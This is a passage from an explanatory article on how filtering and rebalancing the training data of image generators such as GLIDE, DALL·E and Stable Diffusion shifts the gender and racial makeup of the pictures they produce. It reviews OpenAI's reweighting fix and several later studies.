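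To check the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of the image generator GLIDE with identical settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. GLIDE was a direct predecessor of DALL·E 2, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects*. The model trained on filtered data generally produced less explicit images when prompts asked for explicit content. But given the prompt "a ceo", it drew men almost exclusively, while the unfiltered model drew more men than women.

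OpenAI then looked for the same effect in the data. The filters examined only the pictures, so engineers used the captions as a separate check on what had been removed. They compared how often a few words, such as "parent", "woman" and "kid", appeared before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14% and that of "man" by 6%.

The two models differed only in their training data, so this ablation isolates the effect of the filters. The reporting is weak because OpenAI gives no counts for "a ceo" and describes only one model of each kind.

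According to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, OpenAI wanted to filter out sexual content because it could harm women disproportionately. But the filtering harmed women in another way, through erasure.

### Two possible causes

OpenAI suggests two reasons why the filters removed more images of women than of men. The original data may show women in sexualised contexts more often, even if it contains as many women as men. The classifiers may also be biased, either in how they work or in how their makers defined the categories, although OpenAI tried to prevent this.

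There is good evidence that comparable datasets contain sexualised material. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, searched LAION-400M, a smaller forerunner of LAION-5B, for words such as "Desi", "Nun" and "Latina" and repeatedly found pornographic pictures. The dataset's announcement had put the share of such material below 1%. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) cites a Bloomberg finding that 20% of the captions for "Latina" in Stable Diffusion's training data included explicit terms. A filter that removed every picture with such a caption would remove a fifth of the pictures labelled "Latina", even if it made no mistakes.

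Classifier bias is harder to document, but safety classifiers clearly differ in what they flag as unsafe. Early nudity detectors measured the proportion of skin-coloured pixels in a picture, which made them sensitive to lighting and to differences in skin colour, according to *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024). Current classifiers still differ widely. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran four of them over the same 7.94 million training images. One flagged 1.2% of the images and another 12.8%. The team didn't break these figures down by gender, so they show only how much the results depend on which classifier a developer chooses.

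The two causes have different remedies. If the classifier wrongly flags harmless pictures of women, a better classifier would keep them. If the data sexualises women, even a perfect classifier will remove more pictures of women than of men, and the developer has to compensate in some other way. OpenAI said that most of the removed pictures were within policy, so the classifier may have made many errors. But OpenAI didn't say whether the wrongly removed pictures showed women more often than men, and its system card for DALL·E 3, a year later, still lists both causes without separating them.

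### How the repair works

OpenAI's repair worked for either cause. It left out the pictures the filters had removed and gave more weight in training to the remaining ones that resembled them.

OpenAI illustrates the idea with a hypothetical dataset of 100 cat photographs and 100 dog photographs. If a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs, 50 cats and 25 dogs remain, and a generator trained on them would probably draw cats about two thirds of the time. Engineers can correct this by doubling the training loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) for every dog photograph. This has much the same effect as showing the network each dog photograph twice, so the 25 dogs count as much as the 50 cats.

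Real data doesn't come sorted into cats and dogs, and nobody can list every category that a filter might have thinned out. So OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each. Let u(x) be how common pictures like x are in the unfiltered data, and v(x) how common they are in the filtered data. With equal numbers from each dataset, a well-calibrated classifier estimates

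P(unfiltered | x) = u(x) / [u(x) + v(x)]

and P(filtered | x) is the same expression with v(x) on top. Dividing one by the other gives the weight:

w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x) = u(x) / v(x).

Multiplying the filtered frequency v(x) by this weight gives u(x), the original frequency. For example, if the classifier gives a picture a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered data, the weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

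The formula gives the expected answer for the cats and dogs.

| | Share before filtering | Share after filtering | Probability of "unfiltered" | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 50% | 66.7% | 0.43 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Dogs | 50% | 33.3% | 0.60 | 1.50 | 50% |

Dogs get twice the weight of cats, which matches the simple doubling.

The method only works if the classifier isn't too accurate. OpenAI warns that a powerful one might learn the filter's exact rule. In the same example, the filter kept 75 of the 200 photographs, so each remaining photograph, whether of a cat or a dog, makes up a share of the filtered data 200/75 times as large as its share of the original data. A classifier that identified exactly which photographs the filter had kept would give them all the same weight, 0.375, and dogs would stay at one third. OpenAI wanted a classifier that could recognise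 broad categories but give uncertain predictions for individual pictures, so it used a linear probe, a simple model that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a CLIP embedding.

Weighting also can't restore a type of picture that the filter has removed completely. If no photographs of women at the beach survive, the generator will train more often on other photographs of women, but it still won't train on any that show women at the beach.

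OpenAI continued training the filtered GLIDE model with these weights. On the biased examples it had found earlier, the model then behaved much more like the unfiltered one. The changes in the frequency of "man" and "woman" shrank to about 1%. One word became more frequent and the other less, but it is unclear which, because OpenAI lists the two figures in an order that doesn't match its earlier ones. Most of the other words it checked also moved back towards their original frequencies.

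However, OpenAI aimed only to make the filtered model no more biased than the unfiltered one, and explicitly left the bias in the original data out of scope. A model that drew more men than women for "a ceo", as the unfiltered GLIDE did, would still meet that aim. OpenAI later added a separate technique, announced in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, to make the people in DALL·E 2's pictures more diverse.

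### Why did the pictures change so much more than the captions?

The caption figures seem too small to explain why the generated CEOs became "almost exclusively" men after filtering. If "woman" and "man" had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have made up 47.8% of their combined total afterwards. If 30% of the CEOs in the training pictures had been women, and the filters had removed women and men at the same rates as the two words, women's share would have fallen only to about 28%.

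The filters may have removed a much larger share of images in some subjects than the averages show. The word "woman" appears in captions about mothers, athletes and brides as well as businesswomen, and the filters may have treated these differently. But to reduce the share of women among CEOs from 30% to 5% while removing 6% of the images of male CEOs, the filters would have had to remove nearly nine in ten images of female CEOs. That seems unlikely for filters that removed about 5% of all images.

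The captions also don't fully describe the pictures, and OpenAI calls them a proxy. A caption such as "CEO speaks at annual meeting" contains neither word, so removing that picture wouldn't change either count.

The generator may also have enlarged the change, since guidance can exaggerate an imbalance in the data. As an illustration, if a generator cubed the odds it learned and women made up 40% of the CEOs in its training data, they would make up about 23% of the CEOs it generated. Filtering at the caption rates would lower women's share to 37.9% in the training data and 18.5% in the generated pictures. The drop is about twice as large in the output, but still much too small.

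Chance could account for some of the rest, because training involves randomness and two models can differ even when they learn from the same data. Friedrich and colleagues trained the same generator five times on the same filtered images, changing only the random seed, and the average share of unsafe pictures ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%. Some prompts would probably have given different results in the two GLIDE models even without any filtering, and OpenAI may well have chosen "a ceo" because the difference was striking. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI says only that models trained on filtered data "sometimes" produced fewer women.

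Chance alone is unlikely to explain the result, because reweighting the data moved the model back towards its unfiltered counterpart. The filters most likely reduced the number of women, probably through several of these effects together. The CEO result is best read as a striking example rather than an estimate of the typical effect.

### DALL·E 3's looser filters

According to OpenAI's system card for DALL·E 3, the company relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent training images and added narrower ones for important sub-categories, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. (The card describes this as lowering the threshold, but the change let more images through.) OpenAI wanted a larger training set and less bias against generating women, who were over-represented among the images that the sexual-content filter removed.

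A narrower filter seems a better remedy than reweighting if most of the removed pictures were harmless. Reweighting makes the generator rely more heavily on the pictures of women left after filtering, while a narrower filter keeps additional ones. But the generator then probably trains on more borderline sexual material. That may help explain the unrequested racy pictures from early versions of DALL·E 3, although the system card doesn't make the connection. If that explanation is right, a developer must choose between a generator that draws too few women and one that needs more supervision when it draws them.

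OpenAI doesn't report how much loosening the filters helped. DALL·E 3's default pictures showed disproportionately many women, but this is only weak evidence that the looser filters worked, because OpenAI says these default biases resembled those of DALL·E 2, and the two generators differ in many other ways. The card doesn't include a comparison like the one with GLIDE, which would have shown whether the looser filters helped.

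### Filters for quality exclude people too

Developers also discard training pictures for reasons unrelated to safety. Many captions on the web are useless, and some are a single word such as "blank". A common way to remove them is CLIP-filtering, which computes CLIP embeddings of a picture and its caption and keeps the pair only if the embeddings are similar enough. The makers of LAION-5B used this method, so it helped determine what Stable Diffusion learned.

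In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) measured whom such a filter excludes. They took 12.8 million picture-caption pairs from CommonPool, a public collection from the DataComp dataset benchmark, and kept the 30% with the highest similarity scores. DataComp's developers had already removed pairs their own safety filters flagged, so the audit doesn't measure whom those filters excluded. It is useful here because the researchers counted faces as well as words, which OpenAI didn't do.

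The collection contains no demographic information, so the researchers ran 100,000 pictures through Amazon's Rekognition software, which found exactly one face in about 11,000 of them. Male faces outnumbered female faces by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. Women's share of the faces fell from about 41% to 38%.

As a check, the team compared the CLIP embedding of each face with those of photos of people who had stated their gender and race. The table includes this second method's results and the pass rates for some captions.

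| Group | Pairs that passed the filter |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 30% |
| Female faces | 25% |
| Male faces | 28% |
| Black women's faces | 29% |
| Black men's faces | 35% |
| English captions | 48% |
| Captions with "woman" or "women" | 61% |

Captions that name a person in plain English probably match their pictures better than most, so the seemingly good result for women in the last row can't be compared with the average for the whole collection. Captions containing words such as "lesbian", "gay", "bisexual" or "transgender" passed much less often than captions with other identity words. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern with a blocklist for text, but CLIP has no list of forbidden words and wasn't trained to detect offensive content.

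The filter's effect also varied with age. Among people the software judged to be under 20, female faces were more common than male ones and more likely to pass. The pattern reversed above that age, so the filter excluded older women and younger men more often.

Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", meaning that groups that start with few pictures lose a larger proportion of them. The term fits gender and language. English made up 35.5% of the captions before filtering and, at the rates in the table, about 57% afterwards. The term fits race less well. White faces made up two thirds of the original sample, but Black faces passed the filter most often, followed by Latino, White and Asian faces.

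The filter also changed how often certain words appeared with each gender. Captions with "technology" or "career" passed more often when they mentioned men, and those with "queen" or "girl" passed more often when they mentioned women. A generator trained on the filtered data could learn stronger stereotypes even if the overall numbers of men and women stayed the same.

None of this proves that CLIP rejects a picture because it shows a woman or a caption because it says "gay". Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some groups' pictures may come from websites with worse captions. The face-labelling software also makes mistakes. But a generator's training data loses the same images whatever the reason.

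Several mild filters could also combine to produce a noticeable skew. OpenAI's safety filters reduced the ratio of "woman" to "man" in captions by about 9%, and CLIP-filtering reduced the ratio of female to male faces by about 13%. If one dataset went through both and lost women at both rates, the ratio would fall by about 21%, so a dataset that started with equal numbers of women and men would end up 44% female. This is only a rough estimate, because the two figures measure different things in different collections.

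Heavy filtering doesn't guarantee clean data either. Hong and colleagues looked at about 4,100 image-caption pairs from websites classed as pornographic, violent or otherwise unsuitable, and found 211 with sexually explicit captions. All of these had passed DataComp's safety filters.

### Did Stable Diffusion become more biased as it became safer?

Stable Diffusion seems to offer a larger-scale test, since its developer, Stability AI, filtered the training data of later versions more strictly. Wu and colleagues compared three versions and found fewer flagged pictures but more occupations shown with only one gender. They attribute the improvement in safety to the filtering, which might also explain the increase in bias.

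Besides the ten occupations, the researchers tested ten descriptions, such as "attractive person" and "poor person", with 50 pictures for each prompt and version. They measured gender skew as the distance between a gender's share and 50%, so adding 50 percentage points gives the share of the more common gender. The row for women's average share is the average of the results the researchers published for individual prompts.

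| | Version 1.5 | Version 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for sexual content in training data | No | Yes | Undisclosed |
| Size of the denoising network (parameters) | 860 million | 865 million | 2.6 billion |
| Pictures flagged as unsafe | 20.9% | 14.4% | 11.3% |
| Share of the more common gender, occupations | 91.7% | 95.6% | 99.0% |
| Share of the more common gender, descriptions | 89.1% | 85.7% | 91.1% |
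| Women's average share, all 20 prompts | 43% | 35% | 39% |

For occupations, gender bias grew as unsafe output fell. The share of men in pictures of cooks rose from 55% to 72% and then to 100%. But for the descriptions, the skew fell and then rose, and the CEOs were 98%, then 91%, then 100% male.

The change from version 1.5 to version 2.1 matters most, because Stability AI is known to have introduced the filter then. Across all 20 prompts, the average share of the more common gender hardly rose, from 90.4% to 90.7%, but women's average share fell by eight percentage points. The largest falls included "emotional person", from 87% female to 19%, "exotic person", from 73% to 49%, and "attractive person", from 82% to 63%. A filter for sexual content might well remove many pictures of women that suit the last two prompts. Those prompts had produced mostly women before, so showing fewer women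 made their results more balanced, which is why the average skew hardly rose.

This pattern is consistent with OpenAI's finding but isn't strong evidence for it. The share of women among the CEOs changed in the opposite direction from GLIDE's, although with so few pictures the difference is about three women. Stability AI also changed much more than the filter. Version 2.1 used a different part of the LAION data and a larger text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into numbers. Version 1.5's last stage of training had also used pictures with high scores for visual appeal. Any of these differences could affect who appears in the pictures.

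The comparison with SDXL is even weaker evidence, because its denoising network is three times the size, its training data is proprietary, and Wu and colleagues can only speculate that Stability AI filtered that data. Some changes in SDXL have no obvious connection with removing nudity. The share of Asian people among pictures of "a poor person" rose from 25.5% in version 1.5 to 70.5%, and among pictures of "an illegal person" from zero to 67.3%. Wu and colleagues suspect that new training pictures contained stereotypes of Asian people.

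### What filtering achieves on its own target

A developer might accept some loss of balance if filtering greatly reduced the number of harmful pictures. Friedrich and colleagues tested whether it does by training the same generator on collections with different proportions of unsafe images. Their base collection had 7.94 million images, of which a safety classifier flagged 1.2% as unsafe. They removed all the unsafe images for one model and added duplicates of them for others. Each model then produced 10,000 pictures, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts designed to elicit unsafe content.

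| Unsafe images in training data | Unsafe output, all prompts | Adversarial prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% |

Filtering reduced unsafe output without measurably reducing picture quality, but most of the unsafe output remained. Removing every flagged image from the original collection lowered the rate of unsafe output from 20.6% to 16.6%.

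The remaining unsafe output doesn't seem to come from unsafe images that the filter missed. When the team removed every image that any of four classifiers had flagged, 13.6% of the output was still unsafe. The researchers think the generator can combine harmless things it has learned into a harmful scene. Further training on about 3,000 attractive and entirely safe pictures also weakened the benefit of filtering, raising the cleanest model's rate of unsafe output from 16.6% to 25.3%.

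Filtering worked best on nudity and sexual content, the categories most relevant to the sexualised depiction of women. For hateful images, the researchers found no clear relationship between the amount in the training data and the amount in the output. The size of a category didn't predict its effect either. Unsafe images in the original collection added 4.1 percentage points to the unsafe output. Weapons made up 37.5% of those images but added only 0.8 points, while nudity made up 27.9% and added 1.8 points. So there is little reason to expect a 14% fall in captions with "woman" to produce a 14% fall in pictures of women.

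Harmless prompts produced unsafe images about 1% of the time, whatever the training data contained. But the skew that OpenAI found appeared with an ordinary prompt, "a ceo". The two experiments suggest that filtering mainly protects against deliberate misuse, while its demographic side effects reach all users.

That contrast may be overstated. Friedrich and colleagues' main collection consisted entirely of pictures made by other generators, and a model trained on raw web data might produce unsafe images from harmless prompts more often. OpenAI's experience with early versions of DALL·E 3 suggests this. People may also notice sexualisation that a safety classifier misses. For *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), 60 social media users evaluated 1,200 generated pictures of people. They found sexualised content in 22% of the pictures and lighter skin tones in 86.5%, although the generators'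 training was meant to keep them safe for work. The study had no unfiltered model for comparison, so its results don't show whether filtering reduced either figure.

Friedrich and colleagues didn't measure demographic bias, so their experiment doesn't show whether their filtering made women or any other group rarer. But they have released the trained models to researchers, who could repeat OpenAI's 2022 comparison and report the numbers that OpenAI left out. This would mean running "a ceo" and a few dozen similar prompts through the models trained with and without the unsafe images, and counting how many people from each group appear.

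## Can training data be cleaned of race and gender bias?

OpenAI's reweighting corrected the bias that its own filters had added but did not reduce the bias in the original data. A developer who wants a dataset less biased than the web has to edit it further. They can remove pictures that show stereotypes, balance how often each group appears in each role, or delete or change identity words in the captions.

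These edits affect what a generator learns in different ways. Removing stereotyped pictures weakens a specific association, such as between Middle Eastern men and weapons, but also leaves the generator with fewer pictures of that group to learn from. Balancing the data changes the mix of people the generator associates with a word such as "mechanic".

Editing captions doesn't change the pictures. If a developer deletes "woman" from the caption "a woman mechanic repairing a car", the generator still trains on a picture of a woman, but it now associates her with mechanics in general and has one fewer example of what "woman" means. A developer who did this throughout a dataset would remove a label that users could have used to request a woman.

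### How much of the skew comes from the data?

For years, claims that generators inherit their bias from web data rested on small samples, because the datasets don't record who is in the pictures. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the people in nearly the whole dataset. Detection software found about 200 million people large enough in the picture to judge. Three vision-language models labelled a sample, and the team used the labels the models agreed on to train classifiers for the rest. Men made up 42% of the people and women 35%, with the others unclear or mixed. Middle Eastern people appeared with crime-related captions about three times as often as their share of the dataset would predict, and Black people about one and a half times as often.

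The team then compared the data with generated pictures. For words such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they calculated women's share of the pictures in the data whose captions contained the word. They also had two early versions of Stable Diffusion generate up to 100 usable pictures for each word, and calculated women's share of those. A straight line relating the two shares accounted for 63–64% of the variation between words.

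So the data predict fairly well which words produce more women than other words do. But R² doesn't measure the size of the skew. If a generator drew every role 20 percentage points more male than its data, the line would fit just as well. The result therefore doesn't mean that balanced data would remove 64% of the bias. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't White.

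Generators from different developers also have very different skews. *T2IBias* (Sufian, Distante and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models on the same ten prompts about professions and had nine people label the pictures. Qwen-Image drew East Asian people 95–99% of the time for every profession except politicians, who were 98% White. Kandinsky 3.0 drew mostly White people, but 75% of its caregivers were Black. Different training data would explain the differences, although the study didn't examine the data.

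### The bias amplification paradox

A generator that copied its data faithfully wouldn't enlarge a skew, yet Stable Diffusion seems to. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, traced most of the apparent amplification to a mismatch between training captions and test prompts. For each of 62 occupations, they sampled 500 training pictures whose captions mentioned it. They then generated 500 pictures with each of four prompts, such as "a photo of the face of an engineer". If women make up G% of the generated pictures and T% of the training pictures, the amplification is

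|G − 50| − |T − 50|.

An occupation whose share of women falls from 25% in the data to 10% in the output scores 15 points. The table gives the averages for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Training captions used for the comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Random captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only those that don't name a gender | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the test prompt | 6.76 |
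| Similar captions that don't name a gender | 4.35 |
| Random captions, also used as the prompts | 0.68 |

On average, 59.5% of the captions mentioned a gender, while none of the test prompts did. People seem to mention gender more when it is unexpected. Captions mentioned it for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. Pictures captioned just "mechanic" therefore show a higher share of men than the full set, and their captions are the closest match to what a user types.

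The last figure in the table somewhat understates amplification because it includes captions that name a gender. Stable Diffusion draws the named gender 98% of the time, which leaves little room for amplification. Among captions that don't name one, the average was 2.05 points. Both corrections together still left some amplification unexplained, and the amount varied with the prompt's wording. It was 8.72 points for prompts that began "a portrait photo of", compared with 1.11 for "a photo of the face of".

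The correction changes the diagnosis but not the pictures, and someone who types "an engineer" still gets the same male-skewed results. The finding also means that a developer can balance a dataset by gender and still teach a model a male default. Suppose a dataset contains 50 female and 50 male mechanics, with captions that name gender at the rates above. Only 16 of the women and 35 of the men then have captions that leave gender out, so women make up 31% of the pictures with such captions.

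### What happens when the captions change?

Deleting the gender words from that dataset would raise women's share of the plain "mechanic" captions from 31% to 50%, which is their share of the pictures. If women were in only 10% of the pictures, the same deletion could raise their share of those captions only to 10%. Caption scrubbing therefore can't correct an imbalance in the pictures themselves.

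Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues at the AI company Runway ran the most direct test of this in *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems* (2023). They used SDXL to make about 89,000 pictures of people from 57 ethnicities and 170 professions, with roughly equal numbers of men and women. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL by continuing to train them on these pictures. They trained one copy of each model using captions with ethnicity and gender words, and another using captions without them. They tested the models on 340 prompts that mentioned neither ethnicity nor gender, generating ten pictures for each prompt.

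| Model | Women | Lighter skin |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, original | 31% | 81% |
| Fine-tuned, identity words kept | 47% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned, identity words deleted | 61% | 61% |
| SDXL, original | 32% | 91% |
| Fine-tuned, identity words kept | 31% | 85% |
| Fine-tuned, identity words deleted | 38% | 74% |

SDXL's results were much as the arithmetic suggests. The balanced pictures did not improve its gender balance when the gender words were kept, perhaps because the model associated the added women with "woman" rather than with the profession. Deleting the words helped, but only by six percentage points. Stable Diffusion 1.5 improved either way and came closer to equal numbers with the words kept. With the words deleted, men appeared only 64% as often as women. The researchers count that as a gain because their test requires only that women appear at least 80% as often as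 men, but the result would fail the same test in reverse. They leave the difference between the two models for future work.

These shares pool all the prompts, so female nurses could be offsetting male engineers. The prompts also never specified a woman or a particular ethnicity, so the test can't show how much control users lost when the words were removed.

Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, changed whole captions rather than just the gender words. They continued training Stable Diffusion 1.1 on the same million pictures with three sets of captions. One set was the original web text, and a vision-language model wrote the other two. In the pictures that matched their list of occupations, 68% of the people were men. Male terms made up 67–68% of the gendered terms in the model-written captions, compared with 41% in the web captions.

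Before this training, the generator drew men in 52% of its pictures across 150 occupations. Afterwards it drew them in 62% with the web captions and 70% with either model-written set. The training pictures were the same each time, so the captions account for the eight-point gap, presumably because the better, model-written ones accurately described a mostly male collection. But even the version whose captions favoured women drew more men than before, and Brack and colleagues suspect that the pictures are the main influence.

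Results for individual occupations were less predictable. Men made up less than 30% of psychologists in the training pictures and captions, but about 80% in the generated pictures. The team thinks this happened because the data contained few psychologists. If so, balancing the data for a rare occupation may have little effect.

### Why is balancing hard?

Balancing the training data can work well for a single attribute. In another experiment, Esposito and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 35,600 pictures with equal numbers of people with light, medium and dark skin. In the generated pictures, the share of people with light skin fell from 81% to 39%, while the share with medium skin rose from 2% to 26% and the share with dark skin rose from 18% to 34%. Training only on pictures of dark-skinned people raised their share to 81%, so the generator followed the composition of its new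 data quite closely.

The number of groups grows quickly when attributes are combined. Two genders and the seven racial categories that Girrbach and colleagues used make 14 groups for every role, and three age bands would make 42. Suppose a dataset has 5,000 pictures of engineers, and the rarest of the 14 groups has ten. Balancing the groups by cutting each to ten would leave 140 pictures. Balancing them at the dataset's original size would require about 357 pictures per group, so each of those ten pictures would have to appear about 36 times.

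Both methods also leave other cues in place. In *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024) tested the methods on models that recognise objects or write captions. Resampling aims to make each labelled attribute equally common in every group, so that P(attribute | group) = P(attribute). It can make dogs, pizzas and couches each appear equally often with men and women, while the combination of all three still appears mostly with men. It also doesn't adjust for unlabelled features, such as the colours in a picture or the distance between a person and an object.

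The researchers measured what remained by hiding the people in the test pictures and recording how often a model predicted a man or a woman from the surroundings. An unbiased model would predict each equally often, for a ratio of 1.

| Training data for the object-recognition model | Ratio of gender predictions | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.3 | 66.4 |
| Rare combinations repeated | 3.8 | 62.6 |
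| Common combinations cut | 2.0 | 58.3 |
| People repainted as both genders | 1.1 | 66.0 |

The last row shows the team's own method, which uses an image generator to paint either a man or a woman into the same spot, so that the rest of the scene is the same for both. Because the generator introduces its own stereotypes, the researchers made 30 versions for each gender and chose those that fitted the prompt and changed the scene least. Resampling had less consistent effects on the three caption-writing models, and in one of them both kinds of resampling increased the gender bias in the captions.

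That study didn't include training an image generator on the balanced data, but the same weakness probably applies to image generators. A dataset with equal numbers of male and female engineers could still show the men working and the women posing, the pattern Chakraborty and colleagues found in generated pictures.

Removing stereotyped pictures from training data has the same limit as a safety classifier, because many stereotypes appear only across a set of pictures, not in any single one. Some associations, such as those in crime-related captions, are easier to detect, but many of those captions may belong to ordinary news photographs. Controlled tests of this kind of removal are hard to find.

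Balancing also depends on labels, and for race these are often missing or doubtful. More than half of the people in LAION-400M were labelled "unclear" for race. When two people independently labelled 648 pictures for Girrbach and colleagues, their agreement was 0.654 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the software and these people was almost as high (0.638). Better software therefore wouldn't solve the problem, because people disagree too. Skin tone isn't necessarily easier to label. The program that sorted Esposito and colleagues' pictures into light, medium and dark matched human labels 63.4% of the time.

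Non-binary people are nearly absent from this work. Only 596 of the 89,000 prompts in Esposito and colleagues' study described a non-binary person, and the labelling software had no category for non-binary people.

### The text encoder has learned its own bias

Even perfectly balanced training pictures would leave the text encoder in most generators unchanged. The encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, usually comes from an earlier project with its own training data. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, uses CLIP's text encoder. OpenAI has never published CLIP's training data, so Seshadri and colleagues couldn't separate the encoder's contribution to bias from the generator's.

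*LightFair* (2025) measures the encoder's bias by comparing distances between words and pictures in CLIP's shared embedding space. The embedding of "CEO" lay closer to pictures of male CEOs than of female CEOs, and "nurse" lay closer to pictures of female nurses. Across 80 occupations, larger differences in distance were associated with stronger gender skew in the generated pictures. In the six occupations where the team also traced the bias through the image network, the network increased it.

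This doesn't show that the encoder causes the skew. CLIP and Stable Diffusion both learned from the web, so their biases would probably be similar even if neither influenced the other. Girrbach and colleagues found that gender bias in versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M also tracks the bias in that dataset, with an R² between 0.57 and 0.71 depending on the test images. A developer who wants an unbiased generator may therefore have to clean the encoder's training data as well as the generator's.

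Friedrich and colleagues ran a cleaner test, for unsafe content, by changing only the encoder. With all flagged images removed from the training data, 16.6% of the output was unsafe with their usual encoder and 9.6% with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to unlearn unsafe concepts. Changing the encoder lowered the rate by seven points, while filtering had lowered it by only four. They didn't record the race or gender of the people in the images, but the result shows that an encoder can matter more than the training images.

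*LightFair* fine-tunes the encoder until the embedding of "CEO" is equally far from the average picture of a man and of a woman in that job. To protect picture quality, it uses the corrected encoder only in the later denoising steps. It may therefore fail to correct the tendency to show men working and women posing, which forms in the first few steps.

Newer generators can have more than one text encoder, such as FLUX.1-dev, which uses both CLIP and T5. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) corrects only the CLIP part, on the grounds that CLIP carries the prompt's overall meaning while T5 handles finer linguistic structure. This correction would not remove any bias that enters through T5.

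### The best results come from training towards a target

The strongest results come from a method that trains the generator on its own output instead of a dataset. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) set a target, such as equal shares of men and women for every occupation. The generator produces a batch of pictures from one prompt, and a classifier estimates the gender or race of each face. The software then identifies which faces to change so that the batch matches the target with the least alteration. It adjusts the model in that direction, with penalties for changing the rest of the picture or making faces less realistic.

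The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts for 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. They calculated the average difference between the groups' shares within each prompt, so opposite stereotypes in different prompts couldn't cancel out. They used two genders and four broad racial groups because their classifiers couldn't reliably tell finer categories apart.

| Fine-tuned to balance | Gender bias | Racial bias | Bias across combined groups |
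|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Gender only | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Race only | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Gender and race | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

For gender, 0.67 corresponds to a split of about 84 to 16, and 0.16 to about 58 to 42. Most of the remaining gap may be due to chance, because the team used 60 pictures per prompt to measure gender bias, and a perfectly balanced generator would average about 0.10 with that many pictures.

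The table also shows why balancing one attribute at a time isn't enough. Balancing race alone left gender slightly more skewed than before. Balancing both reduced the share of people who looked about 40 or older from 20% to 15%. When the researchers added an age target of 25%, the share rose to 24.8% and the other gains held. The method can evidently handle several attributes if researchers include them.

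It worked less well on prompts that didn't follow the training template, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting." On 40 of these, gender bias fell from 0.60 to 0.32 and racial bias only from 0.39 to 0.30. Training on several kinds of prompt at once also seemed to produce more faces that blended male and female features.

Shen and colleagues got these results by adjusting only the text encoder. For gender alone, adjusting the image network worked about as well (0.22 against 0.23), so success with the encoder doesn't prove that the bias began there. The image network also sometimes learned to produce faces that the classifier labeled as one gender but people saw as the other.

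The team also tested debiasVL, an earlier method that erases gender from the encoder rather than balancing it. When it removed the gender direction from the prompt's embedding, gender bias rose from 0.67 to 0.98. As with deleted caption words, the generator still has to draw a person when it has no information about gender.

Weighting the training pictures can also change a model's default output with very little new data. *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased Dataset* (2024) used about 50 reference images to fine-tune Stable Diffusion on the prompt "nurse", which had produced only women. The fine-tuned model's images included a male nurse, but the paper gives no count, so this shows only that the default can change.

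Fine-tuning can easily increase bias as well as reduce it. Brack and colleagues continued training Stable Diffusion 1.1 on a million pictures chosen for visual appeal and resolution. Men's average share rose from 52% to at least 62%, although the researchers weren't trying to change the gender balance. Anyone who downloads a balanced open model and trains it further on attractive pictures could undo the balancing without noticing.

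## Does leaving race and gender out of the prompt avoid stereotypes?

Users who leave race and gender out of a prompt may expect neutral pictures. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2023) tested this belief on Stable Diffusion in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*. They related it to "colorblindness", the idea that ignoring race is enough to avoid racism. Critics have long argued that colorblindness perpetuates racism.

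An employer can at least choose between applicants without learning their race or gender, but a generator still has to draw someone.

### How ordinary words stand in for race and gender

When a prompt leaves out an attribute, the generator in effect samples it from P(attribute | rest of the prompt). Bayes' rule shows how the other words matter. For gender,

P(man | words) / P(woman | words) = [P(man) / P(woman)] × [P(words | man) / P(words | woman)].

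The first ratio on the right is the overall mix of men and women in the training pictures. The second is how much more often the words accompany men than women. If the pictures show equal numbers of men and women, but captions use "mechanic" for nine men for every woman, a generator that copied its data would draw men 90% of the time when asked for a mechanic. Leaving "female" out of the prompt removes one strong clue to gender but keeps all the weaker ones. Words that hint at race or gender without mentioning either are called proxies.

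US discrimination law has dealt with proxies for race for decades. A lender can discriminate without mentioning race by turning down applicants from certain neighbourhoods, and an employer can do so by rejecting applicants with certain names. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to image generators in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*. They asked three generators for a person with a given occupation, home town or region, or surname, using 50 of each and making 100 pictures per prompt. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to sort the faces into racial categories, and compared the results with US census figures for that job, place or name.

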